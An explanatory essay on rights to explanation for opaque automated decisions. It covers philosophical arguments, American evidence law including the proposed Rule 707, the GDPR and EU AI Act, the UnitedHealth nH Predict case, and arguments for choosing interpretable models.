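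So Vredenburgh's right requires disclosure of the true rule, though not normally of the true cause of an individual decision. If the government had published a formula other than the one it used, the seasonal worker could not have found the mistake. The true rule is easy to publish when it is a simple division. When nobody knows a deep network's general rule, Vredenburgh suggests approximating the network with a simpler model, but Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* warns that such approximations become less reliable as the network becomes more complex.

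Vredenburgh accepts that people may be able to explain some procedures only roughly. If such a procedure imposes serious harms or decides who gets something they are entitled to, she would forbid it when people cannot learn how to comply with its rules. Essential opacity can therefore give people grounds to demand that an institution not use a program at all. She is more lenient when a procedure distributes benefits, such as jobs, as long as all applicants are equally well placed to understand it.

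She also wants institutions to provide free experts. After Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices that said "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. Such an expert removes individual opacity. An expert who sees many cases may also notice a pattern that no single applicant could, such as a bank refusing mostly people with foreign-sounding names.

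Other philosophers doubt that the right is so general. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that explanations help people advocate for themselves only if they are reliable and others can check them, and that insisting on such explanations makes decisions less accurate when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right, though legality, fairness or trust may justify one in particular cases. Choosing between two promising researchers probably involves discovering the criteria in this way. But a bank that refuses a loan because repayments would exceed 40 per cent of income already has its criterion, so the objection gives it little excuse for not explaining the refusal.

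### Would a justification be enough?

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, go further than Vredenburgh and argue that people affected by automated decisions need a justification, whether or not anyone can explain how the program worked. They compare this to an appeal, in which the appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are good without trying to find out what really moved the trial judge.

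Their main example is Tom, who needs a kidney and learns that a program has put him low on the waiting list. Methods like LIME and SHAP can't reliably identify which factors led to his ranking, and wouldn't show whether it is fair. Babic and colleagues would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his likely survival with those of the other patients. They want people, not another program, to do this moral reasoning. In an extreme version of the case, 50 older white patients in poor health all rank above 50 young black patients in good health. It is hard to justify Tom's place on that list, however well one understands the program.

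This proposal is attractive because it offers a remedy even when the program is essentially opaque. Another surgeon who knows nothing about the network can look at Tom's test results and argue that he should be higher on the list.

But a justification can leave out the influence that mattered. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent program that allocates organs fairly except that it marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. They use the example to show that transparency is not enough for trust, but it also shows why transparency is useful. If the program were opaque, the hospital could honestly give a medical justification in most close cases, and the drivers might never find out that their cars had counted against them. The bank in the earlier example could likewise send a sound argument to everyone it refused, including the people it had treated unfairly. Babic and colleagues concede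 that an appeal judge would want to know about a bribe. American courts also look for the real reason when they suspect that a prosecutor removed jurors because of race.

Sometimes the program's output is also the only reason anyone has for a decision, as when a parole board has nothing against a prisoner except his risk score. Tom has a better remedy than the prisoner because people can measure his need for a kidney without the program.

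### Doctors who can question a model

A patient's doctor is usually the expert who examines a medical recommendation on the patient's behalf. Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, argue that doctors do this better if they can see a model's grounds. (Savulescu is an author of both papers.)

They describe a doctor who plans one treatment but finds that a transparent model recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this, learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to carry genes linked to a certain disease, and changes her mind. If the model had made a mistake about ethnicity, she might have noticed that instead.

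The same doctor has two bad options when an opaque model is more accurate than she is. She can keep her plan, knowing it is probably worse, or follow the model without knowing what was wrong with her plan. If the patient asks why she changed the treatment, she can only say that the model is usually right.

Lim and colleagues think hospitals should weigh the benefits of transparency against others, such as greater accuracy, but they don't claim that medicine requires it. Not every explanation helps, either. They cite a study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which explanations did not improve decisions when clinicians did not really understand what the explanations implied.

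They are also wary of using a language model to write justifications for another model's decisions. They compare this to a doctor hiring a skilled rhetorician to defend everything she does. Babic and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking people to write the justifications, but a hospital administrator can also argue well for a decision the hospital would have defended anyway.

### Taking an expert's word in court

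American courts have long had to decide what to do with experts whose reasoning a jury can't follow. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that an expert's methods are reliable before a jury hears the opinion. It suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it, and how often it goes wrong.

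*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) concerned an electrician who blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, chemicals he had worked with. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after receiving massive doses. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when only the expert's *ipse dixit*, or bare say-so, connects it to the data.

These rulings address individual opacity. They assume that the expert has reasons that a judge can examine with help from the other side's experts. Experience can count as a reason, but official guidance from 2000 requires witnesses who rely on experience to explain how it led to their conclusion and why it is a sufficient basis for that conclusion. A chick sexer who could say only that he knew the chick was a cockerel would have trouble meeting this requirement, even if hatchery records showed that he was highly accurate.

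### The proposed Rule 707

A party could avoid these checks by offering a program's output without an expert. For example, a police officer might run a face-matching program and report the result without knowing how the program works. Since 2023 a committee of federal judges and lawyers has been considering how to close this gap. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the committee's latest draft of a new Federal Rule of Evidence, Rule 707. The version published for comment in August 2025 covered "machine-generated" evidence. Most commentators found that term too broad, so the new draft refers to artificial intelligence.

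It applies when a party offers AI output without an expert and the same statement from a witness would count as expert testimony. The party must show that the output:

- will help the judge or jury
- rests on "sufficient facts or data"
- comes from "reliable principles and methods"
- reflects a reliable use of those methods in the case at hand

The party would ordinarily have to provide an expert "to explain how the system of artificial intelligence reliably produced the evidence". In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof of reliability. The party would also have to give reasonable notice, so that the other side had a fair chance to respond. The rule would not apply to facts that courts already accept without proof.

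When nobody can explain how a system works, the committee's note on the draft advises judges to find, in most cases, that the party offering its output has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can still do so if an expert describes how developers trained the system and shows, for example through validation studies, that it seldom makes mistakes. The note therefore lets tested reliability make up for opacity, much as computational reliabilism does, but puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the output. The committee also asks whether the training data represent the people involved in the case and whether the other side and independent evaluators have had access to the system. The defendant would need that access to find out whether a system that is accurate on average has a high error rate for people like him.

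Rule 707 is not in force. The committee decided in May 2026 not to recommend it yet, and according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee above it sent the draft back in June for revision and further study. The drafters planned an October symposium on whether courts need the rule. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged them to discuss whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the wider effort to write AI rules.

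Even if the rule passed, it would do little for a prisoner with a high risk score. The federal evidence rules mostly don't govern sentencing or bail hearings, and state courts have their own rules. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a COMPAS score at sentencing even though the defendant, Loomis, could not find out how the program had calculated it. The court required written warnings about the program's limitations. Loomis could not see the calculation because the developer was protecting a trade secret, so the opacity he complained about was individual.

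### Two rights in European law

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Taylor's *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023) notes that lawyers disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to explanation.

The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. The credit agency could not meet this requirement by sending a complicated formula or listing every step of the calculation, because the customer would not understand either. It might be enough to explain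 how much the result would have changed if the customer's personal data had been different. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The ruling mainly addresses secrecy and lack of skill, so it helps with individual opacity. Even when a network is essentially opaque, an agency can change the data, run the network again and report how the result changes. But the agency can't explain the principles the network actually applied if nobody knows them, and the ruling doesn't make clear what happens then.

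Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a second right, which covers decisions based on the output of most systems the Act lists as high-risk, including many that assess people for credit, public benefits or the risk of reoffending. If such a decision has legal or similarly serious effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, but only where other EU law does not already provide it. Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems.

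Article 86 also deals mostly with individual opacity, because the organisation knows what part the system played and the applicant doesn't. A bank could truthfully answer that its network's score was decisive and that nobody can say why the score was low. The applicant would then know what to challenge, but would still have no reasons to show an expert.

### nH Predict

Institutions sometimes choose opacity but present it as a technical problem. UnitedHealth, an American insurer, used a program called nH Predict, which it described as a "care-support tool", to estimate how long older patients would need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* (2026) recounts an investigation by the news site STAT, which found that managers had set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the program's predictions. For a predicted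 stay of 20 days, the margin was about five hours. A Senate investigation found that the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it introduced the program.

With such a target, having a person make the final decision makes little difference. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that organisations should avoid uses of AI that leave people only checking its outputs. People who keep a larger role can explain their decisions even when an opaque system helped them decide.

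According to a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, patients appealed fewer than one in 500 denials, and about nine in ten of those appeals succeeded. For every 10,000 denials, that means fewer than 20 appeals and at most 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the success rate probably overstates the share of all denials that were wrong. But if even a tenth of the unappealed denials were wrong, about 1,000 patients lost care they should have had and never challenged the decision.

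UnitedHealth resisted disclosure for years. In March 2026 a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to hand over policies, training materials, staff performance records and information about its internal AI review board. People could count appeals or find the 1 per cent target without understanding the program's calculations. However complex the program was, the opacity that hurt these patients came from secrecy, the first of Burrell's three sources.

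Cofone also examines a common excuse for secrecy, that people will cheat if they know how a system works. This is a risk only if people can easily change what the system measures without improving what it is meant to predict. For example, a borrower who starts paying bills on time to get a better credit score has also become less risky to lend to.

People can therefore demand error rates and outcomes for different groups even when a network is essentially opaque. Cofone suggests publishing these figures and letting independent auditors inspect more sensitive material in confidence. A patient can't learn from the figures why the insurer stopped paying for her care, but she may learn that it is worth appealing.

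### Choosing a model that people can read

An institution can also avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to read. In 2019 Cynthia Rudin argued that institutions should do this for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque models afterwards. An explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace the model. If the match is imperfect, the explanation is wrong in some cases, possibly including the case of the person who asked for it.

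Rudin also denied that readable models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful items in a table, such as age and number of convictions. One of her examples predicts that a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years if the defendant:

- is a man aged 18 to 20
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences
- has more than three earlier offences

The rule list predicts no arrest for anyone who doesn't meet its conditions, and it was about as accurate as COMPAS on the same records. The rules may be unfair, but a 19-year-old man with no record can see that they count his age and sex against him, and his lawyer can object.

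Later evidence mostly supports Rudin's view of tabular data. In 2025 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven readable models with seven other common ones on 20 tabular datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. Lim and colleagues mention SERP, a readable score for emergency patients that performs very well. But researchers also reported in 2025 that TabPFN, a deep network trained on millions of artificial tables, beat earlier methods on tables of up to 10,000 rows. Babic and colleagues doubt that simple models can replace complex ones for images and text. Radiologists, for example, have no short list of rules that could replace the network in the Swedish breast-screening trial.

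Banks and parole boards mostly use records in tables, so a borrower or prisoner can reasonably ask the institution to try a readable model first and publish the difference in accuracy. If the opaque model makes 300 mistakes in 1,000 cases and the readable one makes 302, avoiding two mistakes is a weak reason to leave all 1,000 people without an explanation. If the readable model makes 400, some of the people it would wrongly refuse might prefer the opaque one.
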